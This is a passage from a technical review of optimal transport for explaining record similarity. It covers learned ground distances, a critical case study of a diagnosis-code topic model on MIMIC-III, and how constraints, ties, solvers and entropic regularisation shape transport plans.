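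Masses can depend on a model even when no labels are used. The word rotator's distance of Yokoi and colleagues weights each word by the length of its embedding vector. In a two-word text with vectors of length 4 and 1, the words get masses of 0.8 and 0.2, although each occurs once. The cost is the cosine distance, which ignores length.

Yokoi and colleagues argue that the word mover's distance mixes up importance and meaning, because the straight-line distance between two vectors grows when their lengths differ, even if they point the same way. Their alternative uses a vector's length as its mass and the cosine distance between vectors as the cost. They compared the two methods on a benchmark of sentence pairs with human similarity scores, using three sets of embeddings. With the alternative, the correlation with the human scores rose from 0.66 to 0.68, from 0.67 to 0.71 and from 0.64 to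 0.69. It reached 0.76 to 0.78 after they transformed the embeddings with methods from earlier work on sentence vectors, which changed both the masses and the costs. These results support using the altered masses to measure similarity, but they don't test whether readers understand the plans correctly.

### Learning from labels on whole patients

*Global Ground Metric Learning with Applications to scRNA data* (Kühn and Schaub, 2025) uses single-cell data, treating a patient's tissue sample as the record and its cells as the items. Each cell is a list of numbers that measure the activity of its genes. Because no two patients share a cell, a matrix of distances between the training cells would be useless for a new patient. It would also have too many entries for the labels to determine.

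Kühn and Schaub's method, Global Ground Metric Learning, instead learns a Mahalanobis distance ‖L(x − y)‖ that applies to any two cells x and y. Training requires the disease state of each sample, but not of each cell. With thousands of genes, a full matrix L would have tens of millions of entries, so they give it only a small number of rows. This low-rank matrix reduces each cell to a few weighted combinations of genes.

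As in the example with A, B and E, the loss compares a sample with one from the same class and one from a different class. It is zero when the sample from the same class is closer by at least the chosen margin. Another term penalises large entries in L. To limit the number of comparisons, the algorithm uses only a few neighbours from each class. Each update differentiates through the transport problem, so the plans between whole samples determine which differences between cells affect L.

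The method assumes that patients with the same disease state are actually more similar to each other than to other patients. This assumption may fail if a class contains several distinct forms of a disease, because the loss would still pull patients with different forms together.

Kühn and Schaub tested it on three data sets, covering kidney disease, breast cancer and heart attack. Each contains 31 to 132 tissue samples and 191,000 to 714,000 cells, from which they drew 1,000 cells per sample. They kept the 7,734 to 8,433 genes with above-average variance. In each of ten random splits, they trained on half of the data and tested on the rest. The table shows the average accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on patients. Local Fisher discriminant analysis, the strongest competitor, learns a distance from individual cells.

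| Ground distance | Kidney disease | Breast cancer | Myocardial infarction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (straight-line) | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Manhattan (sum of differences) | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Local Fisher discriminant analysis | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Global Ground Metric Learning | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The learned distance was the most accurate on all three diseases, but its lead varied with the distance it was compared to. For myocardial infarction, it beat the Euclidean distance by 43 percentage points but the Manhattan distance, which needs no training, by only 7. The numbers of patients are also small. The smallest data set has 31 samples, so half of it is about 15, and a single error changes the accuracy of a split by more than 6 points.

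Kühn and Schaub call the learned distance interpretable, but they do not examine individual transport plans. They compute the matrix M = LᵀL and interpret its diagonal entries as the importance of each gene in telling the disease states apart, and its off-diagonal entries as interactions between genes. They list the five most important genes for each disease and find studies that link them to the disease or to related processes. For example, earlier work had associated HSPA4 with the spread of breast cancer to the lymph nodes, and DUSP1 with protection against kidney injury.

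This is good evidence that the list is plausible, but weak evidence that it is faithful. Biologists have studied many genes in connection with common diseases, so a literature search might also find links for genes with low weights. A diagonal entry also doesn't account for how much a gene's activity varies between cells. If it hardly varies, the gene has little effect on the distances even with a high weight. A stronger test would be to remove the top genes and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing other genes.

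Kühn and Schaub ran one test with a known answer. They generated artificial records from three classes that differed only along one axis and only in one of three groups of points. Their method recovered that axis and reached an accuracy of 0.96, compared with 0.24 for the Euclidean distance. The learned weights can therefore identify the right feature when a single one separates the classes. But real genes are often correlated, so several different weightings might separate the classes about equally well.

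### Separating classes and judging relatedness

A biologist would normally call two cells similar if they are of the same type, such as two immune cells. When Kühn and Schaub plotted cells from the breast cancer data, the Euclidean distance grouped them by cell type and didn't capture the disease state, while the learned distance grouped them by disease state. A transport plan with the learned costs may therefore match a diseased cell with a diseased cell of another type, even if a healthy cell of its own type is available. An expert could reject this match as biologically wrong, but it would still correctly show how the classifier compared the two patients.

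Neither grouping is wrong, since the labels recorded only disease. In *Supervised Tree-Wasserstein Distance*, Takezawa, Sato and Yamada (2021) place words on a tree, where the distance between two words is the length of the path between them, and learn from document labels where each word should attach. Earlier methods used trees to approximate distances between embeddings quickly. Takezawa and colleagues explicitly aim instead for a tree that puts documents with the same label close together, whether or not it preserves the original distances between words.

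Distances learned from labels can still be acceptable to an expert if the differences that separate the classes are also the ones the expert cares about. But high accuracy doesn't show that they are. For example, if one hospital treats most of the severe cases and also has its own coding habits, training on severity can produce distances that reflect those habits.

One remedy is to average the learned and Euclidean distances. Kühn and Schaub did this for the breast cancer data, and the averaged distance separated cells by both type and disease state. This could make the matches easier for a biologist to accept. However, plans computed with the averaged distance would explain a different model from the one whose accuracy appears in the table.

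### Learning from observed movement

Some methods use no class labels and learn from examples of how items have moved. Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport*, call their version ReshapeOT. It takes a few pairs (x, y) in which an item is known to have moved from x to y, and combines them into the matrix

Σ = Σ_n (x_n − y_n)(x_n − y_n)ᵀ,

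up to the weight given to each pair. The new ground distance between any two points x and y is

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ(I + ηΣ)⁻¹(x − y)),

where I is the identity matrix and η sets how strongly the observed movements count. At η = 0 this is the Euclidean distance. Larger values make movement cheaper in the directions in which items have moved before. If all the observed movements run north to south, Σ has the value 1 in that direction and η is 3, then distances from north to south shrink by half and distances from east to west stay the same.

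This formula gives the distance directly, so there is no loss to minimise and no plan is used as a gradient. The solver computes a plan only after the costs are fixed. The method favours plans that resemble past movements, whether or not those plans help separate classes.

Naumann and colleagues tested ReshapeOT on hourly measurements of air pollution in an Italian city and of conditions in a low-energy building. The task was to match each day's measurements at one hour to the same day's measurements at a later hour. They gave ReshapeOT five correct pairs and measured the error as the average distance between the predicted and true positions. For a one-hour gap, the error fell from 0.44 with Euclidean costs to 0.20 on the pollution data, and from 0.25 to 0.06 on the building data. For a six-hour gap, it fell proportionally less, from 1.36 to 1.18 and from 1.82 to 1.26. Giving ReshapeOT only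 one correct pair also reduced the error.

Shuffling the pairs tested whether the correct pairing mattered. On the one-hour tasks, most of the improvement disappeared, with errors of 0.36 and 0.21. On the six-hour task in the building, the error was 1.98, worse than with the Euclidean costs.

They also compared the features that contributed most to the predicted movement with those that contributed most to the true movement. For a one-hour gap, the agreement score rose from 0.87 to 0.97 for pollution and from 0.69 to 0.89 for the building, where 1 is perfect agreement. Because the researchers knew the true matches, they could verify that better costs improved both the matches and the explanation drawn from them in these tests.

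A single linear transformation can't represent every kind of movement. When Naumann and colleagues rotated two crescent-shaped clouds of points by 90 degrees, the linear version reduced the error only from 1.33 to 1.06. A non-linear version with 40 known pairs reduced it to 0.10.

They then applied the non-linear version to the autumn migration of birds in North America. With Euclidean costs, the plan between weekly positions included a lot of east-to-west movement, which is implausible for that season. After they added the routes of four tracked birds, the plan mostly followed the north–south routes. This is weaker evidence than the tests on sensor data, because they judged the result from maps and chose the four birds by hand as representative. They acknowledge that unrepresentative movements can mislead the method.

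*Ground Metric Learning on Graphs* (Heitz, Bonneel and colleagues, 2019) places the items on a graph and learns a weight for each edge, which sets how easily mass passes along it. It learns these weights from snapshots of a distribution, so individuals need not be tracked. The method looks for weights under which the least-cost route from the first snapshot to the last passes close to the snapshots in between. The paper uses it to model how the colours in a series of images change with the lighting. The weights are chosen to reconstruct the sequence accurately, not to classify anything. Other methods start from an observed transport plan and infer the costs behind it.

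Movements between diagnosis codes are hard to observe, because a patient's successive admissions do not show one code turning into another. Models of hospital admissions therefore need another source for their costs, such as class labels or code embeddings that the model learns jointly with topics.

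## A worked case: hospital admissions and diagnosis codes

In *Distilled Wasserstein Learning for Word Embedding and Topic Modeling* (2018), Hongteng Xu, Wenlin Wang, Wei Liu and Lawrence Carin proposed a way to learn distances between diagnosis codes from hospital records without class labels. They also made an early, explicit claim that transport helps people understand admissions. Their model can compute the transport plan between two admissions and explain it by the distances between the code embeddings. As a result, they write, "the admissions of patients become more interpretable and predictable."

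Xu and colleagues illustrate the claim with the schematic discussed earlier, which shows the plan between mild and severe diabetes. It does not show an experimental result, and its codes for nephropathy (kidney disease) and stroke are not among the 56 disease codes in the experiments. The plan appears as a grid in which dark squares mark large entries, such as the one from diabetes to nephropathy. Another panel shows the embeddings of these two codes close together. A reader can conclude from the two panels that the plan matches the codes because they are close in the model's embedding space.

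Xu and colleagues wanted embeddings that ignore the order of the codes. Word2Vec, a widely used method, learns a word's embedding from the words near it, but hospital records list codes by priority, so adjacent codes may have no clinical connection.

### Admissions as barycentres of topics

The model has a fixed number of topics, each of which is a distribution over codes. A topic for kidney patients might have most of its mass on the codes for chronic kidney disease and anaemia. Each admission has a weight λ_k for each topic k, and its weights sum to one.

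In an ordinary topic model, the weighted average of the topics approximates the admission. Xu and colleagues use a Wasserstein barycentre instead, which is the distribution y that minimises

Σ_k λ_k W(b_k, y),

where b_k is the k-th topic and W is the transport distance. Suppose one topic consists only of diabetes and another only of kidney failure, with equal weights. The ordinary average has half its mass on each code. A barycentre can instead put its mass on a third code whose embedding lies between them, such as chronic kidney disease.

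### How plans train the distances

Training alternates between two updates. The first keeps the embeddings fixed and adjusts the topics and weights so that the barycentres reproduce the admissions more closely. The second keeps the topics fixed and moves the embeddings. For each admission, the algorithm finds the closest topic and computes the plan between the two. It adds up these plans over the admissions to get a matrix with entries t_ij, and then moves the embeddings x_i to reduce

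Σ_ij t_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖².

The more mass the plans move between two codes, the more strongly this update pulls their embeddings together. Up to a constant factor, the sum equals Tr(X L Xᵀ), where the columns of X are the embeddings and L is the Laplacian matrix of a network that links the codes. The algorithm averages the matrix of t_ij with its transpose to get a symmetric matrix S, then subtracts S from the diagonal matrix of its row sums to get L.

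This sum has no term that pushes codes apart and would be zero if all the embeddings coincided, so Xu and colleagues add a penalty for moving far from the current embeddings. But the printed algorithm takes one gradient step at a time, starting from the current embeddings, where the penalty's gradient is zero. In practice, the step size and the limited number of passes through the data probably do more to prevent a collapse. Unlike this sum, the supervised losses described earlier also push records with different labels apart.

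The two updates form a loop because the distances between codes determine the optimal plan, and the distances between the codes it matches are then shortened. Suppose an admission has half its mass on diabetes and half on hypertension, and its closest topic has half on kidney disease and half on heart failure. The four embeddings form a rectangle with sides of 1 and 1.05. The topic stays fixed, and each update shortens the distance between matched codes by a fifth.

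| Distance | Start | After 1 update | After 5 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes–kidney disease | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Hypertension–heart failure | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Diabetes–heart failure | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Hypertension–kidney disease | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Initially, the cost of matching diabetes with kidney disease is only 5% lower than the cost of matching it with heart failure. After five updates, it is less than a third of the heart failure cost, although the records haven't changed. If the sides of the rectangle had been swapped, the same admission would have drawn diabetes towards heart failure. A user who sees only the final plan and distances can't tell how much of the gap comes from the data and how much from earlier plans.

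The full method also changes the topics and combines the plans for thousands of admissions, so the data can outweigh a small initial difference. Xu and colleagues trained one version from random embeddings and another from Word2Vec embeddings. They found similar accuracy for both and took this as evidence that the method is robust to its starting point. However, equally accurate models can match different codes, and the paper does not compare the two versions' plans.

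A short learned distance also doesn't imply that one disease leads to the other. When the cost is a metric, the mass that an admission shares with its topic can stay in place and have no effect on the embeddings. Training then pulls codes that have more mass in the admission than in the topic toward codes that have less, and vice versa. Diabetes and kidney disease could therefore appear together in many admissions without being pulled directly toward each other. They would move closer if some admissions had more of one and less of the other than their topic does.

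### Two versions of the cost

Xu and colleagues found that the embeddings barely moved if both updates used the same costs, because little was left to improve once the topics and weights had adapted to the current distances. They therefore raise every cost to the power τ = 0.5 when they update the topics, so that costs of 1 and 4, for example, become 1 and 2. They call this distillation, after a technique in which a "student" model learns from the softened outputs of a "teacher".

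They chose τ by experiment. With τ = 1, which leaves the costs unchanged, training accuracy rose very slowly. With τ = 0.25, it rose quickly but levelled off too low because the smoothed costs gave too little guidance.

The paper is inconsistent about which costs it smooths. Each entry of the cost matrix is the straight-line distance between two embeddings in the statement of the learning problem, but the squared distance in the formula for updating the embeddings. With τ = 0.5, the topic update would use the square root of the distance under the first definition and the distance itself under the second.

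The choice can change the result completely. The topics for diabetes and kidney failure again serve as an example, with their embeddings one unit apart and chronic kidney disease exactly halfway between them. The table gives the weighted transport cost of two candidate barycentres, without the algorithm's entropy term.

| Cost of moving one unit of mass | All mass on chronic kidney disease | Half each on diabetes and kidney failure |
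|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Distance | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Square root of distance | 0.71 | 0.50 |

With squared distances, the barycentre is an admission with chronic kidney disease alone. With plain distances the candidates tie, and with square roots of distances chronic kidney disease is the worse choice. The plan between two admissions can also depend on the cost, as the earlier example with three codes on a line showed. Anyone who displays a plan from this model should therefore state which cost they used.

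### Accuracy with and without transport

The experiments used 11,086 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients, with 56 disease codes and 25 procedure codes. Half of the admissions went to training, a quarter to validation and a quarter to testing. The model had eight topics, and each embedding had 50 dimensions.

A nearest-neighbour classifier then sorted admissions by whether the patient died in hospital and, as a separate task, by whether the admission was elective, urgent, emergency or newborn. *Interpretable ICD Code Embeddings with Self- and Mutual-Attention Mechanisms* (Luo, Xu and Carin, 2019) points out that hospitals generate the codes for billing at the end of the stay, so the mortality task is not quite a forecast.

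The table gives the accuracy in per cent. The learned embeddings in it started from Word2Vec.

| How the classifier compares admissions | Death, k = 1 | Death, k = 5 | Type, k = 1 | Type, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted code counts, no embeddings | 69.98 | 75.32 | 82.27 | 88.28 |
| Average of Word2Vec embeddings | 70.42 | 75.21 | 84.88 | 89.16 |
| Average of learned embeddings | 71.52 | 75.44 | 85.54 | 89.28 |
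| Transport with Word2Vec embeddings | 70.61 | 75.92 | 84.08 | 89.06 |
| Transport with learned embeddings | 70.65 | 76.00 | 84.35 | 89.61 |

In predicting deaths with five neighbours, transport with learned embeddings had the highest accuracy, at 76.00%. Transport with fixed Word2Vec embeddings reached 75.92%, a difference of two patients on a test set of about 2,770 admissions. Averaging the learned embeddings, without transport, reached 75.44%, or about 16 fewer correct answers than learned transport. With one neighbour, averaging was more accurate than transport, at 71.52% against 70.65%, a difference of about 24 patients.

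Such small gaps are hard to interpret. The paper gives 90% confidence intervals of less than 0.1 points either side, but they come from 20 training runs evaluated on the same test set, so they don't include the uncertainty from the choice of test patients. For an accuracy of 76% on 2,770 admissions, that uncertainty gives a standard error of about 0.8 points, although a comparison of two methods on the same patients is more precise. The paper also doesn't report how many patients died, so readers can't compare these figures with the accuracy of always predicting survival.

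The classifier that averages embeddings doesn't match any codes, yet it performed about as well as the one that uses transport, so reaching this level of accuracy did not require the matches. For any admissible plan T, the difference between the average embeddings of two records is

Σ_ij T_ij (x_i − x_j).

Every admissible plan gives the same result, even one that matches each code with its least suitable counterpart, so the distance between the averages can't be used to choose between sets of matches. The two classifiers may still disagree about individual patients, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

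Xu and colleagues note that comparing averages is much faster than computing transport, and conclude that the trained models are therefore easy to deploy on large data sets. A hospital that compared averages would make its predictions without computing a transport plan, so any plan it displayed would explain a comparison that the classifier had not made.

The third task, recommending procedures, doesn't use a plan at prediction time either. The method recommends procedures whose embeddings are close to those of the patient's diseases. For lists of five procedures, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 34.28% with embeddings that started from Word2Vec, 32.59% with Word2Vec alone, and 30.81% with embeddings trained from scratch.

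### The evidence for interpretability

Xu and colleagues offer a graph and a table as evidence that their results make clinical sense. The graph links each code to its four nearest neighbours, and they enlarge three of its clusters. One cluster groups a coronary bypass operation with heart failure and other conditions that can follow surgery. The table lists the top three codes in each topic.

Both describe what the model learned about codes in general. Neither they nor the supplement show a transport plan between two real admissions, so the diabetes schematic is the only illustration of how transport would make an admission interpretable.

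Some of the topic descriptions also go beyond the codes in the table. Xu and colleagues describe one topic as diabetes and its cardiovascular complications, but its top three codes are an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries, a type of heart attack and anaemia after bleeding. They describe another as serious cardiovascular disease, although its first two codes are an underactive thyroid and gout. Codes further down the lists might justify these descriptions, but they aren't printed in the paper. Xu and colleagues don't interpret three of the eight topics.

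The conference published three anonymous reviews of *Distilled Wasserstein Learning for Word Embedding and Topic Modeling*, and none of the reviewers asked to see a transport plan between real admissions. One doubted that anyone but a medical expert could judge whether the clusters were meaningful. The same reviewer found the gains in accuracy modest, the opening figure overloaded and the passage about "transfer" between codes ambiguous. Another wanted a clearer reason for using the Wasserstein distance to compare admissions.

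### Wrong names for codes

A reader has to know what two codes stand for to judge a match between them. MIMIC-III uses ICD-9-CM, the American version of the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, and the paper gives at least four ICD-9-CM codes wrong or misleading names.

| Code | Name in the paper | Meaning in ICD-9-CM |
|---|---|---|
| 311 | Mycobacteria | Depressive disorder, not elsewhere classified |
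| 276.2 | Hyperosmolality | Acidosis |
| 274.10 | Nephropathy | Gouty nephropathy, unspecified |
| 992.0 | Stroke | Heat stroke and sunstroke |

Code 311 is among the top three codes in two topics. The supplement describes it as a skin disease caused by mycobacteria, but *2015 ICD-9-CM Diagnosis Code 311* lists it as a depressive disorder. The skin disease is 031.1 in the *ICD-9-CM Tabular List of Diseases (FY12)*. The error probably comes from a missing zero, since the supplement also prints 038.9, the code for unspecified septicaemia, as 389. Some of the entries under 311 could therefore be cases of 031.1, but that category covers infections such as Buruli ulcer, which are far rarer among hospital patients than depression.

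The paper's main text labels diagnosis code 276.2 as hyperosmolality (an excess of dissolved substances in the blood) and includes it in a cluster described as cardiovascular diseases. In the US CDC's list, 276.2 is acidosis (an excess of acid), and hyperosmolality is 276.0. The paper's supplement gives the correct name. Both conditions are disorders of fluid and chemical balance, so the code doesn't fit the cluster's description under either name.

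The remaining two codes come from the drawing of mild and severe diabetes. *2015 ICD-9-CM Diagnosis Code 274.10* lists the kidney disease code as kidney disease due to gout, although the drawing is supposed to show a complication of diabetes. The code for "stroke" means heat stroke and appears in the chapter *Effects of heat and light*.

The paper gives conflicting names for two more codes, so at least one name for each must be wrong. The topic table lists 997.1 as cardiac complications, while the supplement lists it as visible blood in the urine. Procedure code 33.1 appears as an incision of the lung in one place and a spinal tap in the other.

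These errors can mislead people reading the results, though they don't affect the model's accuracy, because it treats codes as arbitrary identifiers and would make the same predictions under any names. If a plan moved mass from 311 to atrial fibrillation, a doctor using the paper's list would see a skin infection matched with a heart condition, when the patient had depression. Xu and colleagues considered the cluster with 276.2 clinically reasonable while giving the code the wrong name. Checking only whether matches look reasonable could miss the same kind of mistake.

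### Plans between diagnoses and procedures

A year later, Luo and colleagues, who included two of the original authors, did display plans for real patients. These plans connect the diseases in one admission with its procedures, rather than comparing two admissions. The model is meant to recommend procedures for a given set of diseases.

The model first gives each disease a weight, using a small neural network known as self-attention. The weights μ_d sum to one. It then scores each procedure p by

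Σ_d μ_d (u_d · v_p),

where u_d and v_p are the embeddings of disease d and procedure p, and recommends the procedures with the highest scores. Transport plays a part only in training. There the weights serve as the masses of the diseases, the procedures that the patient actually received have equal masses, and the cost is one minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings. The training loss includes the resulting transport cost, multiplied by 0.1. As in the 2018 method, training alternates between computing plans and updating embeddings.

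The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for lists of five recommended procedures. The small data set has 247 disease codes, the medium one 874 and the large one 2,765, and each has around 30,000 admissions.

| Method | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither self-attention nor transport | 39.1 | 35.3 | 27.8 |
| Self-attention only | 38.9 | 34.6 | 26.6 |
| Transport only | 38.8 | 35.7 | 23.8 |
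| Both | 39.7 | 37.2 | 28.4 |
| The 2018 method | 32.4 | 27.9 | 20.5 |

Adding transport to self-attention raised the score by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Without self-attention, transport made little difference on the smaller datasets and lowered the score by 4 points on the largest. Transport can therefore help train better embeddings, but this doesn't establish that a plan explains a recommendation.

To explain a recommendation, Luo and colleagues compute a new plan between the patient's diseases and the five recommended procedures. In their examples, the plan matches end-stage kidney disease to haemodialysis and cardiac arrest to cardiopulmonary resuscitation. These matches are plausible, but the model computes the plan after it has chosen the procedures based on their scores. The plan can match a procedure to a disease other than the one that contributed most to its score.

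Suppose a patient has kidney failure and sepsis, each with weight 1/2, and the model recommends haemodialysis and ventilation, each with mass 1/2. All embeddings have length one, so the product u_d · v_p is the cosine similarity. The similarity values are invented for this example.

| | Haemodialysis | Ventilation |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | similarity 0.9, adds 0.45 to score, mass 0 | similarity 0.5, adds 0.25 to score, mass 1/2 |
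| Sepsis | similarity 0.8, adds 0.40 to score, mass 1/2 | similarity 0.3, adds 0.15 to score, mass 0 |

Kidney failure contributes more than sepsis to the score for haemodialysis, 0.45 against 0.40. But the optimal plan matches haemodialysis entirely with sepsis, because sepsis is a poor match for ventilation. The total transport cost of this plan is 0.35, compared with 0.40 for the opposite matching. A doctor who read the plan as the reason for the recommendation would conclude that kidney failure did not contribute to it. The terms μ_d (u_d · v_p) give the correct breakdown of the score and don't require solving a transport problem.

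If the recommended procedures have equal masses, as they do in training, each of the five also has to receive a fifth of the total disease mass. A procedure the model recommended by mistake would still appear with one or more diseases that seem to call for it. Luo and colleagues judged their examples by inspection. They had no correct pairings to compare against, since the records don't state which disease led to which procedure.

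Showing why two real admissions count as similar doesn't require transport. Alcaide and Aerts (2021), in *A visual analytic approach for the identification of ICU patient subpopulations*, compare MIMIC-III patients by their shared diagnoses and, unlike Xu and colleagues, account for the order of the codes. A shared diagnosis adds ln(1 + 1/r) to the similarity, where r is its position in the list that ranks it lower. In their example, sepsis is second in one patient's list and fourth in the other's, so r is 4 and sepsis adds ln 1.25, or 0.22. A urinary tract infection adds 0.18 and hypertension 0.15, for a total of about 0.56.

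Each of these terms belongs to a diagnosis that both patients have, so the breakdown directly describes their similarity, unlike the breakdown of a transport distance. But in the method of Alcaide and Aerts, diagnoses that are related but do not count as the same, such as diabetes in one patient and diabetic kidney disease in the other, add nothing to the similarity. A transport distance can reflect such a relationship if its ground distance places the two codes close together.

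## How constraints and solvers shape the plan

A transport plan must move all the mass in one patient's record to the other's, so a diagnosis that only one patient has must still be matched with something, whereas it adds nothing to Alcaide and Aerts's similarity measure. Some matches therefore result from the constraints of the transport problem, even when the items have little in common, and others depend on the solver.

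### Forced matches

Suppose admission F has diabetes and hypertension, each with mass 1/2. Admission G has the same two codes and a wrist fracture, each with mass 1/3. The invented cost of reaching the fracture is 9 from diabetes and 8 from hypertension, and the cost between diabetes and hypertension is 2, as before. The optimal plan leaves 1/3 on each shared code and moves the remaining 1/6 from each to the fracture. The unrelated fracture adds two matches to the plan, and they account for the whole distance of 17/6, or about 2.83.

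Forced matches can also change which record is nearest. Admission H has only kidney disease, which has a cost of 1 from diabetes and 1.5 from hypertension, so H's distance from F is 1.25. A nearest-neighbour classifier would treat H as much closer to F than G is, even though H shares no code with F and G contains both of F's codes.

Wang and colleagues give a similar example with text. The word mover's distance from "awful" to "happy" is 1.43. The distance from "awful" to a text with the words "sad", "lost", "key", "evening" and "restaurant" is 1.50, so "happy" is nearer. "Sad" is only 1.20 from "awful", but it can receive only a fifth of the mass. The rest must go to the other four words, at distances between 1.49 and 1.75.

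A display that shows only masses hides the problem, because in the plan from F to G the match between diabetes and the fracture looks half as strong as the match between diabetes and itself. Printing the cost next to each mass would help, as long as the reader also knows which costs are normal for related codes.

### Competition between matches

A plan can also assign an item's good partner to another item. The next two admissions have two codes each, and each code has mass 1/2. The costs in the table are invented.

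| From \ to | Heart failure | Asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Bronchitis | 4 | 2 |
| Eczema | 10 | 5.5 |

Bronchitis is closer to asthma than to heart failure, but the optimal plan matches bronchitis with heart failure and eczema with asthma, for a total cost of 4 + 5.5 = 9.5. Matching bronchitis with asthma and eczema with heart failure would give a total of 2 + 10 = 12. With masses of 1/2, the transport distance is 4.75 instead of 6. The plan matches bronchitis with heart failure because this adds only 2 to the cost of matching it with asthma, while the same change would add 4.5 for eczema.

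The match for bronchitis therefore depends on what else is in the patient's record. If the patient had a wrist fracture instead of eczema, and matching the fracture cost 10 for heart failure and 9 for asthma, the total would be 13 with bronchitis matched to heart failure and 12 with bronchitis matched to asthma. The plan would then match bronchitis to asthma, even though nothing about bronchitis, asthma or heart failure had changed.

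An optimal plan minimizes total cost, so it can match bronchitis with heart failure even if bronchitis has a closer partner. A doctor who sees the match may wrongly conclude that the two are the closest pair under the model's learned cost, but many other cost matrices would make the same plan optimal. Listing each item's nearest partner alongside its match would show where competition for partners made them differ.

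### How many matches an exact plan contains

Exact solvers usually return a vertex, or corner, of the set of admissible plans. A vertex has at most n + m − 1 nonzero entries, but the actual number can depend on arithmetic unrelated to meaning.

If two sentences have 20 equally weighted words each, every vertex pairs the words one to one, so the plan has 20 matches. If the second sentence has one more word, the masses are 1/20 and 1/21, and every vertex has exactly 40 matches. For a group of r words from the first sentence and s from the second to exchange mass only among themselves, r/20 must equal s/21, which happens only when the group includes every word. The matches must therefore connect all 41 words, directly or through other words, which takes at least 40 matches. The bound allows no more than 40.

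Adding one word doubled the number of matches. The one-to-one pairs in the Obama and President example also depended on both sentences having four words of equal mass.

### Ties and sudden switches

Suppose the cost between eczema and heart failure is 7.5 instead of 10. Both ways of pairing the codes now add up to 9.5. Peyré points out that a single number determines the plan between two records of two items. Here that number is s, the mass that goes from bronchitis to heart failure. It can be anything from 0 to 0.5, and because the two pairings tie, every value gives the same transport distance, 4.75.

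The plan the user sees then depends on the solver. A solver that returns a vertex matches bronchitis entirely with heart failure or entirely with asthma, and the choice may depend on the order of the codes. An interior-point solver, which approaches the optimum from inside the set of plans, can return a mixture. Sinkhorn's algorithm splits bronchitis equally between the two conditions because entropic regularisation favours the most even of the tied plans.

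When two plans are nearly tied, a small change in one cost can also change the whole plan. At a cost of 7.6 between eczema and heart failure, the only optimal plan matches bronchitis with heart failure. At 7.4, the only optimal plan matches bronchitis with asthma. Every match in the plan changes, although the transport distance falls only from 4.75 to 4.70. In *ColNanoVDR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use entropic plans to train a small search model to imitate a large one. They cite such jumps under small changes in the embeddings as a reason not to train on exact plans.

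Exact ties are rare when the costs come from embeddings with many decimal places. They are more likely when costs take only a few values, such as path lengths on a tree, or when items lie on a line. In the earlier example with three codes on a line, the optimal plan under squared distances moved all the mass by one unit. Under ordinary distances, that plan ties at a cost of 1 with the plan that leaves the shared code in place, and only the latter shows that the patients have a diagnosis in common.

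In *Rationalizing Text Matching*, Swanson, Yu and Lei (2020) describe a way to break ties between optimal plans when two records have the same number of equally weighted items, by adding a random number between 0 and δ to each cost. With probability one, the altered problem has a single optimal plan, which pairs the items one to one and costs at most δ more than the true optimum. They didn't need this in their experiments because Sinkhorn's algorithm almost always found a one-to-one plan without it.

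Random noise makes the plan unique, but in a tie it also determines which explanation the user gets. Solving the problem several times with different noise is more informative, because matches that change between solutions are not well determined by the records and costs. The dual potentials f and g provide another check, since an exact vertex is the only optimal plan if C_ij is strictly greater than f_i + g_j for every pair without mass. The plan between admissions A and B passed this check.

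### The effect of epsilon

Entropic regularisation removes the jumps by spreading the mass. It minimises

Σ_ij T_ij C_ij + ε Σ_ij T_ij log T_ij,

where the second sum is lowest when the mass is spread evenly. The bronchitis example, with the original cost of 10, is small enough to solve by hand. Let p be the mass that goes from bronchitis to heart failure. The row and column sums then require p from eczema to asthma and 0.5 − p on each of the other two pairs. The transport cost is 9.5p + 12(0.5 − p) = 6 − 2.5p, so the whole objective is

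6 − 2.5p + 2ε [p log p + (0.5 − p) log(0.5 − p)].

Its derivative is −2.5 + 2ε log(p/(0.5 − p)), which is zero when

p/(0.5 − p) = exp(2.5/(2ε)).

| ε | Bronchitis to heart failure | Bronchitis to asthma | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4.75 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 5.03 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 5.30 |
| Towards infinity | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5.38 |

For the same patients, codes and costs, the plan pairs bronchitis almost exclusively with heart failure at ε = 0.1, but divides it almost equally between heart failure and asthma at ε = 5. As ε grows, the plan approaches a_i b_j, which does not depend on the costs.

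The 56% in the row for ε = 5 comes from a setting that the designer chose, often for speed or smooth gradients, so it doesn't mean the model is 56% sure that bronchitis corresponds to heart failure.

The effect of ε also depends on the scale of the costs, because the formula uses the ratio of cost to ε. Multiplying all four costs by ten changes the plan in the same way as dividing ε by ten. Arase, Bao and Yokoi (2023), in *Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Unbalanced Word Alignment*, fix ε at 0.1 but first rescale the costs to run from 0 to 1. This rescaling changes the costs in the example to 0.25, 0, 1 and 0.4375, and p becomes 0.41 instead of 0.50. When a model learns its costs, training can make plans look sharper just by increasing all the costs while ε stays the same.

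An entropic plan moves mass even between identical records. Suppose a record has two items with mass 1/2 each, one unit apart. When the record is compared with itself at ε = 1, the plan leaves only 0.37 of each item's 0.50 in place and swaps the rest, although leaving everything in place would cost nothing. Peyré describes a correction, the Sinkhorn divergence, which subtracts half of each record's regularised distance to itself. This corrects the distance, but the result then depends on three transport problems, and the plan between the two records comes from only one of them.

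Sinkhorn's algorithm also has to run for long enough, because each rescaling can undo part of the previous one. In the example at ε = 1, one pass over the rows and columns gives this plan:

| From \ to | Heart failure | Asthma | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronchitis | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Eczema | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The columns add up correctly, but bronchitis has a mass of 0.69 instead of 0.50. Further passes correct this. Lower values of ε need more passes, so a designer who lowers ε to sharpen the plan without adding passes may display one that doesn't fit the records.

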